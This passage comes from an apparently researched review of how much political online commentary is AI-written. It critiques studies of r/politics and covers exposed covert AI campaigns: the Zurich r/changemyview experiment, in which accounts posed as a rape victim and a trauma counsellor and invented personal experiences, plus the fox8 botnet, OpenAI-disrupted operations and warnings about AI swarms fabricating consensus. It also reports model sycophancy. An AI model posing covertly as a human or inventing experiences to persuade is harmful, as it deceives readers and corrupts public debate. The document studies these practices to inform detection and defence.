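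The most relevant work on Europe is about images. Kruschinski and Votta (2026) studied the 2025 German federal election in *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, and added that year's Dutch election in another article. According to the newsletter *Grok Chose Reform*, the second article covers nearly 65,000 posts from more than 3,000 accounts. AI-generated visuals appeared in 1.3% to 1.4% of the posts, or about 900. Far-right actors, mainly the AfD in Germany and the PVV in the Netherlands, published over 55% of this material. Posts with AI visuals were mostly unlabeled and had higher median engagement than posts without them.

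A post with a real photograph and a caption by ChatGPT would not count towards the 1.3%, nor would readers' comments. A tracker that Votta helped to build for the German campaign had similar limits. It looked for AI-generated images and videos in Facebook and Instagram posts, including paid advertisements, by parties and leading candidates (AlgoSoc, 2025). These projects show that politicians made modest use of AI imagery in two elections, but they did not measure how many comments came from a language model.

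### Platforms without a count

There appears to be no published estimate of the AI-written share of political comments on Facebook, YouTube or news sites. This gap is awkward because most research on comments before ChatGPT was done on Facebook and news sites. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) measures AI-generated text in news organisations' articles, but not in the reader comments below them.

Limited access to data is a large part of the reason. In *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues complained that platforms' strict data-sharing rules were holding back research on coordinated campaigns, so they built artificial campaigns from pieces of real ones. Grimme, a co-author, later ran experiments with planted messages that deal with the same shortage. Researchers can use artificial campaigns to test a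 detector, but not to measure how much AI text a platform contains. Many Facebook discussions are also visible only to people who have logged in or joined a group. Each news site keeps its own comments, so researchers would have to collect them publisher by publisher.

Even a researcher with full access to every reply on X would struggle to classify most of them, because they are so short. *DACTYL* (2025), a collection of texts for testing detectors, notes that GPTZero accepts only texts of at least 250 characters, and that tweets usually have far fewer. La Cava and colleagues chose Reddit partly because its users write at length, and they say that X and Bluesky would need detectors made for short text.

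Even for Reddit, the data from La Cava and colleagues end in December 2024, and their count is hard to extend because Reddit limits access to its data. In the two years since, language models have improved a great deal and many more people have started using them, so the figures for r/politics are best treated as historical.

### The Georgia figure

Without counts of AI text on X, reports tend to cite figures about accounts instead. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), whose full headline is a question about how often a bot is writing the comments, appeared on the eve of the November 2026 midterm elections. It covered an analysis of Georgia's race for governor by Cyabra, a company that looks for manipulation online. Cyabra said that in some periods, including the week of a debate, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts it classified as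 inauthentic.

Cyabra's figure doesn't show how much of the text came from a language model, because the reported analysis classified accounts. "As many as" also means that one in four was the maximum, with lower shares at other times. A campaign would be most likely to use fake accounts during debate week, but real supporters also reply quickly and repetitively then, which can make their accounts look suspicious.

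Cyabra said hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another and joining the same conversations. Its marketing chief said the accounts looked for heated discussions among real people and amplified them. The accounts attacked both candidates. Cyabra did not establish who ran them, whether they were in the United States, or what they wanted.

The one-in-four figure is Cyabra's estimate of inauthentic activity at its peak in one race. Cyabra may well have found real networks, but it sells this kind of analysis and benefits when the problem looks large, and the news report gives no error rate for its classifier.

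### Why web pages cannot stand in for comments

Studies of the web as a whole report much larger percentages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, ran about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through a detector called Open Pangram. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third.

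Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, got a similar result from a different archive. They sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, and by the end of that period their detector classified about 35% as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew's overall figure is lower, at 10%, because a sample of everything online includes a lot of text from before 2022.

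In Pew's data, the detector flagged about 1.1% of pages on .com sites before ChatGPT's release, presumably nearly all by mistake. That error is small compared with the 9.35% flagged in early 2026, but it would account for most of a figure as low as the 1.28% for r/politics, which comes from another detector with its own error rate.

The one-third figure should not be applied to comments, because people publish web pages and write comments for different purposes. Dolezal and colleagues think that money drives most of the growth in AI text, and a company that earns from search traffic or advertising has good reason to produce pages cheaply. Most people who comment on politics earn nothing from it. Among web pages, too, the share of AI text seems to depend heavily on the site's purpose. In early 2026, Pew's detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov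 pages.

The AI-generated share varies just as much among sites where the public contributes the text. Sun and colleagues, who estimated it at 2.5% for Reddit, put it at roughly 40% on Medium and Quora, according to La Cava and colleagues. Medium hosts essays and Quora hosts answers to questions, both of which a chatbot can produce from a single prompt. Because sites differ this much, an average for the web is a poor guide to the share in a Facebook thread about immigration.

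The sampling also underrepresents comments. Dolezal and colleagues kept only the longest paragraph of each page and discarded the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. On a news page with an article and 300 short replies, the longest paragraph would nearly always come from the article. The sample also covers only publicly accessible pages, not discussions behind a login.

Finally, Pew's one-third figure and the 1.28% for r/politics come from different dates, so the gap between them doesn't show that political comments remain largely free of AI text. The r/politics figure is from September 2023. In the second half of that year, Pew's detector flagged just 2.8% of .com pages, old and new together, and that share has more than tripled since. The AI-written share of political comments may have risen similarly, stayed low, or overtaken the share for web pages, and no published count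 is enough to tell which.

The table sets the main figures side by side. Only the first two rows are shares of comments that a detector classified as AI-written.

| Study | Place | Period | Unit counted | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Cava and colleagues | r/politics | September 2023, its highest month | Comments of 250 tokens or more | Fast-DetectGPT, threshold 0.99 | 1.28% |
| La Cava and colleagues | r/teenagers, the highest of 51 subreddits | February 2023 | Comments of 250 tokens or more | Fast-DetectGPT, threshold 0.99 | 8.46%, probably with many false positives |
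| Sun and colleagues, cited by La Cava and colleagues | Reddit | January 2022 to July 2024 | Posts | Trained classifier | About 2.5% |
| Grimme | Social media, US presidential election | 2024 | Messages, grouped by user, time and topic | RoBERTa classifier | Rising |
| *Beyond speculation* | Social media, many languages | 2024 | Texts that fact-checkers had examined | AI-text detectors | 2.15% |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | US campaigns' websites, emails and X posts | 2023 to 2025 | Campaigns' own content | Pangram for text | Under 10% |
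| Kruschinski and Votta, as reported in *Grok Chose Reform* | Germany and the Netherlands | 2025 elections | Social media posts | Identification of AI-generated visuals | 1.3% to 1.4% |
| Cyabra, as reported by WSB-TV | X, Georgia governor's race | 2026, highest periods | Replies from accounts classed as inauthentic | Vendor's account analysis | Up to 25% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language web | July 2026 | Web pages | Open Pangram | 10% of all pages, over a third of those since ChatGPT |
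| Dolezal and colleagues | Web | Mid-2025 | Newly published websites | Pangram v3 on the longest paragraph | About 35%, including AI-assisted text |

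## Effects of AI text on the tone and positions of political threads

A few hundred AI-written comments a month could change how everyone else in a large forum writes, or they could go unnoticed. Researchers have looked for changes in two kinds of polarization. **Ideological polarization** is the distance between the two sides' political positions, and **affective polarization** is the dislike and distrust each side feels for the other. They often rise together, but people can move further apart on an issue such as taxes and still discuss it politely.

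In the August 2026 version of *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Gavin Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's release pushed liberals and conservatives on r/politics further apart while making their comments more civil. Their figures give good reason to doubt that the release pushed the two sides apart. Neither side's slant changed much in the winter after the release, and the apparent divergence comes from the year they used for comparison.

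### r/politics before and after ChatGPT

Wang and colleagues collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after it. Political talk varies with the seasons, so they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (winter 2022–23 − autumn 2022) − (winter 2021–22 − autumn 2021)

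The method assumes that, without ChatGPT, the change from autumn to winter would have been the same in both years. To exclude newcomers, the sample was limited to people who had commented at least once between June and the start of December 2021.

Each comment received a political slant score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) based on its vocabulary. The score used weighted phrases that one party said more often than the other in the 2021 Congressional Record, the official transcript of speeches in Congress. For example, "gun violence" counts as liberal, while "illegal immigrants" and "gas prices" count as conservative. Each comment author was classed as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by their average score from June to the start of December 2021.

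They measured toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier that predicts what fraction of human raters would call a comment toxic. They also calculated a hostility score from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The score measures how close the average vector of a comment's words is to the vector for "hate".

| Estimated effect of ChatGPT's release | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors | Standard deviation across comments |
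|---|---|---|---|
| Slant | −0.0030 | +0.0026 | 0.035 |
| Hostility | −0.0039 | −0.0043 | 0.121 |
| Toxicity | −0.0022 | −0.0017 | 0.325 |

According to Wang and colleagues, the slant effect would move a median liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, although the shift is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. At least half of all comments score zero, presumably because they contain no partisan phrases, so even a small move away from zero passes many of them.

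The slant score is also a weak measure of political position. Wang and colleagues compared it with seven machine-learning classifiers of political leaning. All seven correlated with it positively, but none explained even 0.1% of its variation. This is partly because the score picks up topics as well as opinions. "Money laundering" is on the Republican list, so a commenter who accuses Donald Trump of it gets a more conservative score. This may be why conservative-leaning commenters appear to have written 3.5 million of the comments and liberal-leaning commenters only 2.2 million. Two other papers, *Integrated or Segregated?* (2024) and *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021), class r/politics as left-leaning.

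### The problem with the comparison year

The estimated effect is the difference between the changes in two winters, so a change in either winter could produce it. Adding the coefficients in the main regression gives the change in each winter. Wang and colleagues also ran a placebo test that set ChatGPT's release a year early, which gives the change in a third winter, assuming the test covers the same months. Negative numbers in the table mean a move in the liberal direction.

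| Change in slant from autumn to winter | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | −0.0003 | −0.0001 |
| 2021–22 (comparison year) | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| 2022–23 (ChatGPT released) | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |

Both groups barely moved in the winter after ChatGPT's release, but each moved about 0.003 towards the centre in the comparison year. Subtracting the comparison year's movement makes it look as if ChatGPT drove them apart.

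The odd result in the comparison year most likely comes from how Wang and colleagues labelled authors. They based the labels on comments from June to the start of December 2021, which includes all of the comparison year's autumn. Someone who posted four comments that autumn would be labelled liberal if just one of them, about a shooting in the news, contained the words "gun violence". If her winter comments were about other things and scored zero, she would appear to have moved to the centre, although her views may not have changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, shouldn't affect the change in 2022–23, because both the autumn and the winter of that year fall outside the labelling period.

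The placebo tests support this explanation. A placebo test should show roughly no effect, but with the release date moved a year earlier, the estimates were +0.0033 for liberals and −0.0030 for conservatives, about the same size as the main result but in the opposite direction. This happened because 2021–22, the unusual year, had changed from the comparison year to the year being tested. Wang and colleagues instead take the estimates as evidence that no trend towards polarization existed before ChatGPT.

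The test that moved the date six months earlier also suggests that the labelling affected the results. In its comparison year, liberals moved left by 0.0033 and conservatives moved right by 0.0018 at the end of May 2021, when the labelling period began. Both groups drifted back when the period ended at the start of December. That was almost exactly a year before ChatGPT's release, so the labelling could also explain why the estimated shift appears abruptly in the release week. A third test, which used the date of the November 2022 midterm elections, showed no divergence. This is consistent with the labelling explanation, because the labelling period covers the weeks on both sides of the date in that test's comparison year.

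Wang and colleagues found that the shift was about four times as large among less active commenters, defined as those below the 90th percentile for commenting. They infer that these people relied on ChatGPT more. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, since an average of three comments varies much more than an average of three hundred. In the ChatGPT winter itself, the slant of less active commenters on both sides changed by no more than 0.0002.

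The evidence that less active authors used AI has the same weakness. Compared with the year before, their comments were about three words longer and looked less human to a detector. But during the winter of ChatGPT's release alone, the average length of their comments changed by less than a fifth of a word, and the comments began to look slightly more human.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a deviation from the previous year's pattern rather than an absolute divergence, and that their results concern what people posted, not what they believe. Labelling commenters only by their comments from June to August 2021 would remove the overlap with the comparison months. Without that check, the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT pushed the two sides apart.

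### Too few AI-written comments for the reported shift

The shift would be hard to attribute to AI text even if the comparison year were sound. On r/politics, the share of long comments that detectors identified as AI-written peaked at 1.28%. If 1% of comments were AI-written and they caused the whole shift of 0.003, they would have to lie an average of 0.3 further from the centre than the comments they replaced, or more than eight standard deviations. At a share of 10%, the average difference would need to be 0.03, a little under one standard deviation, which is at least possible.

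The detector counts may greatly understate how common AI-written text was, because La Cava and colleagues left out anything under about 190 words, and the average comment in the before-and-after study has 34. But the shift appears in the week of ChatGPT's release, and it is hard to believe that the new chatbot was already writing a tenth of the forum's comments.

A few AI-written comments could also have a wide effect if their readers began to write differently. Wang and colleagues suggest this for tone, but they attribute the shift in slant to the AI-assisted replies themselves. The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is an error in the comparison, because that explanation requires no AI-written comments.

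Wang and colleagues chose to apply the "LLM-assisted" label to the 30% of comments with the lowest human-likeness scores, so the label cannot be used to estimate how common AI-written comments were. They report similar results with cut-offs of 10% and 50%.

The scores come from OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, which does poorly on text from later models. On average, it rates the r/politics comments 29% likely to be human, although three of the four three-month periods in the study came before ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues print one comment that certainly contains AI text, because the person who posted it introduced it as ChatGPT's opinion. The detector rates it 13% likely to be human. The median for all comments is 16.5%, and a quarter of them score below 1%, so this comment may not be among the lowest 30%.

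Random errors cancel out over millions of comments, as Wang and colleagues argue, but the detector's errors probably depend on length and style, and the comments it labels "LLM-assisted" are longer than the rest. Their explanation for the shift relies on this label, though the main estimates of slant do not.

### Whether AI replies echo the post

Wang and colleagues propose that AI-assisted replies echo the post they answer, a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. To test this, they grouped replies by the leanings of the person replying and the person being answered, and by whether the reply had the "LLM-assisted" label. Replies with the label moved further from their author's usual slant towards the slant of the thread. This makes replies between allies more partisan and replies between opponents more moderate. They argue that the overall result is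 more polarization, because people reply mostly to those they agree with.

Length could explain some of this. A long reply has more room to repeat the phrases in the post, and anyone who answers a post about gas prices at length is likely to write "gas prices", whatever their politics. Some of the labelled replies may therefore be long human comments that stay on topic.

A simulation with an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, provides better evidence that language models lean towards agreement. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) took threads from the 2016 presidential election on two subreddits, one for Donald Trump's supporters and one for Hillary Clinton's. They removed the last comment from a thread and had the model write a replacement in the role of a particular user. Some prompts contained a real user's past comments, while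 others contained one invented comment that strongly supported or opposed the subreddit's candidate.

When GPT-4 played a supporter, it backed the candidate in more than half of its comments. It criticised the candidate in fewer than 30% of its comments when it played an opponent, and many of the others were neutral. When given real users' histories, it wrote almost no dissenting comments, even though 11% of the histories in the Clinton forum and 22% in the Trump forum were hostile to the candidate.

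The bias towards agreement is large, but its cause isn't certain. Every thread came from a forum of supporters, so the model may have been imitating the comments around it. Cirulli and colleagues also used GPT-4 to classify the comments, and any classification errors would affect the result. They didn't tell the model outright to argue against the candidate, although someone running a campaign of fake accounts presumably would. The simulation provides little evidence about what current models do when an operator wants an argument.

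### Tone

The fall in hostility on r/politics is more credible than the shift in slant, because hostility fell during the winter of ChatGPT's release itself and hardly changed in the comparison year. The fall was small, at 3% to 4% of a standard deviation. Toxicity fell by less than 1% of a standard deviation, which was only marginally significant. Wang and colleagues found no notable overall change in anger, fear, sadness or surprise.

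ChatGPT may not have caused the drop in hostility. Hostility fell most among the most active users, who showed the fewest signs of using AI, and it also fell in comments that the detector classed as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments made the whole forum more civil. Alternatively, people may have calmed down after the midterm campaign, which ran through the autumn of 2022 and had no equivalent in the autumn of 2021. The placebo tests don't settle this because they all concern slant, not hostility.

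The fall in hostility also probably does not reflect lower affective polarization. Conservatives' hostility fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals. If dislike of the other side had faded, hostility should have fallen more in replies to liberals.

Comparing individual comments gives clearer evidence that AI text has a different tone. La Cava and colleagues used classifiers to score long Reddit comments for support (empathy and emotional warmth), status (admiration and appreciation), conflict and other social signals. In advice, information and chit-chat forums, comments they flagged as AI-written scored higher than human ones on both support and status. In discussion forums, which include r/politics, the AI-flagged comments still scored higher on status and lower on conflict, but human comments scored higher on support. This may be because people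 in political arguments back their allies as well as attack their opponents.

A detector that looks for predictable wording may be more likely to flag bland, polite comments, including human ones, which would exaggerate the contrast. An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers know where each text came from. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

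With AI help, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry. Wang and colleagues report the same combination for r/politics, but here there was no thread to echo. AI help can evidently make an opinion look both stronger and more polite without sycophancy towards another commenter.

Most writers did not want to seem more extreme, but it was hard to stop the AI text from having this effect. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference. Using a model trained on readers' ratings to choose among several drafts cut the effect by about half. However, writers liked the chosen drafts less, apparently in part because these also made them sound less confident.

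The effect on a whole forum depends on how many people use AI. If 1% of comments each seemed 4.5 points more extreme, the forum's average would rise by 0.045 points, which no reader would notice. The experiment's paragraphs were also at least 100 words long, about three times the length of the average r/politics comment, and a model has less room to change the tone of a one-line reply.

### AI writing tools in live discussions

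People in a real thread answer one another, so AI help for one person can affect what everyone else reads and writes. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, tested this with 680 Americans in January 2025. They put participants in groups of five on a site that resembled Reddit, and each group had three ten-minute discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. They assigned each group at random to one of four tools, all running on GPT-4o, or to a control group without AI:

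- a chat assistant beside the thread;
- ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral;
- feedback on draft comments;
- ideas for starting a conversation.

All four tools led people to write longer comments. With the chat assistant, the average length rose from 18.8 to 28.6 words. People seldom copied the assistant's text; only 13% to 16% of comments in that condition directly overlapped with it.

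Every tool increased the number of "dislike" reactions, and participants with the chat assistant or the conversation ideas rated others' comments as less informative and lower in quality than the control group did. Møller and colleagues also report that participants rated the replies they received lower with every tool except the ready-made replies. When they adjusted for age, party and other characteristics, however, only the conversation ideas had a clear effect, lowering ratings by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Each condition had only 27 or 28 groups, and the members of a group all read the same thread, so the evidence is weaker than the total of 680 participants might suggest. The results also combine all three topics, only one of which was political.

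The tool always offered one ready-made reply of each kind, so a person choosing at random would have agreed a third of the time. In the discussion of basic income, participants chose to agree 51% of the time and to disagree 20%. Some of the agreement in AI-assisted threads may therefore come from the people using the tools.

The tools also made participants more likely to suspect one another of using AI. Participants in the control group thought that 14% of the others had used AI, although their site had no AI tool and the rules banned outside ones. In the groups that had a tool, the figure was 38% to 44%. Part of the increase may have come from recognising AI text, which many described as generic or robotic, but participants with a tool could also guess that the others had one.

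This may help explain why Röttger and colleagues found the opposite effect on trust. They gave 802 readers 20 pence for each of four political paragraphs and let them send any part of it to the writer. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the writer could return some of it, so sending more money showed more trust. Readers sent about 1.6 pence more to writers who had used AI. Nobody had mentioned AI to the readers, and they read finished paragraphs instead of taking part in a discussion. The money measures trust in one unknown writer, which could rise without any increase in trust in the news media or the government.

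## Covert AI accounts that were exposed

A detector can only estimate whether a language model wrote a comment. Exposed campaigns often provide better evidence, such as a confession or the campaign's own prompts. These cases prove that people secretly post AI-written political comments and can do so for months without anyone noticing. The cases can't show how common this is, because nobody knows how many campaigns are still hidden.

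### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts on r/changemyview that posted AI-written comments as if they came from ordinary members. Members who post an opinion there award a symbol called a delta to anyone whose argument changes their mind. The researchers wanted to know how often language models could earn deltas from people who didn't know AI was involved.

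*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes three versions of the experiment. In the personalised version, the model received other models' guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history. The generic version omitted these guesses, and the third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

The researchers knew that the forum bans AI-generated comments, but said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They also said they had checked every comment by hand for harmful content. Even so, their accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

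The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission said it had formally warned the lead researcher. But the university refused to block publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members. Within days, the university said that the results would not be published after all and that it was investigating how the researchers had worked, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company was considering legal action.

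According to Dataconomy, no member of the forum flagged the accounts during those four months. Some may have had suspicions they didn't share, but the experiment became known because the researchers disclosed it. An operator without ethics oversight would have had no reason to disclose it.

After the announcement, Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked about the forum's members, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" People also brought up trust in some of the roughly 1,500 replies to the moderators' post. These reactions come from people who chose to respond, so they don't measure how much trust the forum lost. But any loss probably followed the announcement, since members who thought people had written the comments had no reason to trust the forum less before then.

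### What the accounts wrote

Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them, posted by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. The archive may be incomplete, because The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783. Many, but not all, of the comments were about politics.

The median comment had 226 words, whereas comments on r/politics average 34. At least three-quarters had 200 words or more, long enough to be included in detector studies that leave out short comments.

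Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model, Llama 3.3, label the features of each comment.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreement or correction | 93.3% |
| Appeal to an outside source, such as a law or a research report | 74.8% |
| Concession or partial agreement | 72.6% |
| Claim of personal experience | 64.7% |
| Reference to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| Claim to an identity of the commenter's own | 42.9% |
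| Claim of formal training or expertise | 3.9% |

Most comments conceded a point and disagreed with the rest, citing an outside source, a personal experience or both. A language model has no personal experiences, so if the labels are right, about two-thirds of the comments falsely claimed a personal experience.

The accounts probably addressed posters' personal traits in fewer than the reported 46% of comments. The label for references to the other person's identity was meant to cover remarks about the poster's own characteristics, but in the published examples the model applied it to comments that merely mentioned "teenagers" or "American tourists".

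Jaidka and Ahmed argue that human commenters on the forum write differently from the AI accounts. They cite earlier research in which most human counter-arguments made no appeal to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. Length may explain part of the contrast, since a 226-word comment has room for a concession, a source and an anecdote. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI-written comments with human replies in the same threads, but they call that comparison a priority for future work.

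### The persuasion claim

The researchers circulated early results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Dataconomy reports that all three versions persuaded people three to six times as often as human commenters did, and that personalised comments succeeded 18% of the time.

These rates are hard to reconcile with the raw counts. If 18% was about six times the human rate, people succeeded about 3% of the time and the weakest AI version about 9%. But The Decoder reports that the accounts earned 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, lower than the rate for any of the three versions. The researchers presumably left some comments out of the calculation, and their choice of which ones could have changed the result.

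The comparison with people is also uneven. The researchers wrote no comments themselves, so the human rate comes from ordinary users, who may reply with a joke or a single line. The AI-written comments were long, and each was chosen from several candidates. Many also contained invented life stories. A person who falsely claimed to be a trauma counsellor might earn more deltas too, so the results can't separate the model's skill at arguing from the effect of lying.

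Even an accurate count of deltas would show only that posters said they had changed their minds, on a forum where people go to have their opinions challenged. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. Some forum members also asked how the researchers knew that the posters were human. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, call the research flawed but consider the ethical breach more serious. With the results withdrawn, the experiment is good evidence that AI-written comments can pass as human on a busy forum, but it doesn't reliably show how persuasive they are.

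### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found an earlier network of AI accounts by searching Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. Accounts that posted ChatGPT's output without checking it sometimes posted these refusals by accident.

The phrase alone did not reliably identify covert AI accounts. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of the 9,112 accounts that had used it and found that 76 probably belonged to people sharing text written by ChatGPT. But some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three dubious websites, including fox8.news, which led the researchers to a network of 1,140 accounts. These accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency and used stolen photographs to look like real people.

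Without those mistakes, the researchers would probably have missed the network. Botometer, a program for spotting automated accounts, rated nearly all of the fox8 accounts as human. GPTZero gave their tweets almost no chance of being AI-written, even the ones in which ChatGPT named itself. OpenAI's detector at the time looked more promising, so Yang and Menczer tried it on 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. It flagged 815, but they found only a few suspicious accounts among the 250 with the highest scores.

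In Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), Menczer writes that he and his colleagues found fox8 because its coders were "a bit sloppy", and that it was probably the tip of the iceberg. More careful operators could have filtered out the refusals or used a model that didn't refuse. This is a good reason to expect that other networks went undetected, but their number can't be inferred from fox8. The network also may not have been influential. Menczer says the accounts gained significant numbers of followers, but the 2023 paper gives an average of 74, about 14 of which were other fox8 accounts.

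### Political operations that OpenAI found

A company that runs a language model can see what its users ask for, so it can identify AI-written comments without a text detector. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes reports on covert campaigns whose accounts it has banned. It rates each campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest) to 6.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation in the Philippines that posted thousands of comments on Facebook and TikTok, mostly praising President Bongbong Marcos or attacking Vice-President Sara Duterte. OpenAI named the operation High Five and linked it to a marketing firm, Comm&Sense Inc. On Facebook, the comments appeared under mainstream news reports. The comments were typically no more than ten words long, far too short for a text detector to classify.

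The firm's prompts showed that it wanted to flood the comment sections, but its comments drew little engagement. Each comment that OpenAI found online had fewer than ten likes, replies or shares, and most had none. The firm generated several hundred comments for one ABS-CBN News post that received about 23,000, so its share was probably between 1% and 3%. OpenAI placed the operation in category 2.

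AI-generated comments can more easily dominate a small thread. The same report covers Sneer Review, an operation of likely Chinese origin that posted mainly on TikTok and X. One of its TikTok videos made a false sexual allegation against Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in her region. The video displayed 199 comments, and OpenAI saw the operation generate 220 for it, so most of the displayed comments were probably AI-written.

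It is unclear how many real people Sneer Review reached. Its two TikTok videos had a combined 25,000 likes, and its main X account typically got around 10,000 views per post, but the operation faked comments and may well have faked likes and views too. OpenAI rated it at the low end of category 3 if the figures were genuine, and lower if they weren't.

In both cases, OpenAI's investigators linked activity in ChatGPT accounts to public posts. Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave OpenAI the lead on another operation in the report, one that argued both for and against American tariffs.

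Operators of covert accounts were still using ChatGPT in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The operators posted on five platforms and replied to real writers on Substack, a newsletter site. OpenAI gives no total for these replies. Typical posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the institute's website, where 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copied from elsewhere.

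OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers a likely Chinese campaign that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it benefits if people associate criticism of them with foreign propaganda. It does acknowledge that the campaign exploited existing public concerns, and says there was no sign that the campaign had shifted opinion. Most of the campaign's posts got little or no visible engagement.

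The company also sees only part of what operators do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some use several models. Chinese operators have also been encouraged to run open-weight models on their own computers, where OpenAI can't see what the models write. Its reports therefore disproportionately cover operators who were willing to use an American company's chatbot despite the risk that the company would notice.

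### The warning about AI swarms

Menczer and 21 co-authors warn of a possible next step, the malicious swarm, in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in January 2026. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and pursue a shared goal. The accounts vary what they write, adapt to people's responses, and can work across platforms with little human supervision.

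Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned about "synthetic consensus", the false impression that many independent people agree. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a swarm of AI accounts might make a fringe view look normal without presenting any evidence. The researchers also expect people to lose trust in platforms and in one another as they realise how much online speech may be AI-generated. A swarm could also spread doubts about courts or election authorities. They present these harms as conditional, with much depending on how platforms are designed and run.

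In *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (2019, revised 2023), Truong, Lou and colleagues simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts, based on real follower links on Twitter. Each simulated user posted new messages or reshared messages from its feed, favouring those that were appealing, popular and recent. The researchers added fake accounts that posted only low-quality messages, then measured the average quality of messages in users' feeds.

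The fake accounts did the most damage by getting users to follow them, which the researchers call infiltration. When each user had a 10% chance of following each fake account, average quality fell to less than half its normal level. When that chance was 1%, giving the fake accounts' messages 32 times as much exposure reduced quality only to around 70% of normal, as did making all the messages irresistible to share.

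The ranking depends on the strengths the researchers chose to test. If each user has a 10% chance of following a given fake account, that account gets about 1,000 followers in a community of 10,000, whereas the fox8 accounts averaged 74 followers across all of Twitter. The simulation also contains no language models and doesn't model users' opinions or trust. It supports the claim that well-followed fake accounts can crowd out better information, but it can't show that readers would come to believe in a false consensus.

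In a second simulation, described in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), accounts run by language models coordinated without human intervention to promote a political candidate and a shared hashtag. The people they tried to influence were also simulated.

Researchers differ somewhat on how far the threat has arrived. Menczer wrote in February 2026 that it was "no longer theoretical" and that the evidence suggested operators were already using these tactics. In October, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Schroeder and colleagues expect people and AI to run operations together first. The two statements are compatible because fox8 and Sneer Review both used accounts that replied to one another to look popular,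 but people directed the campaigns.

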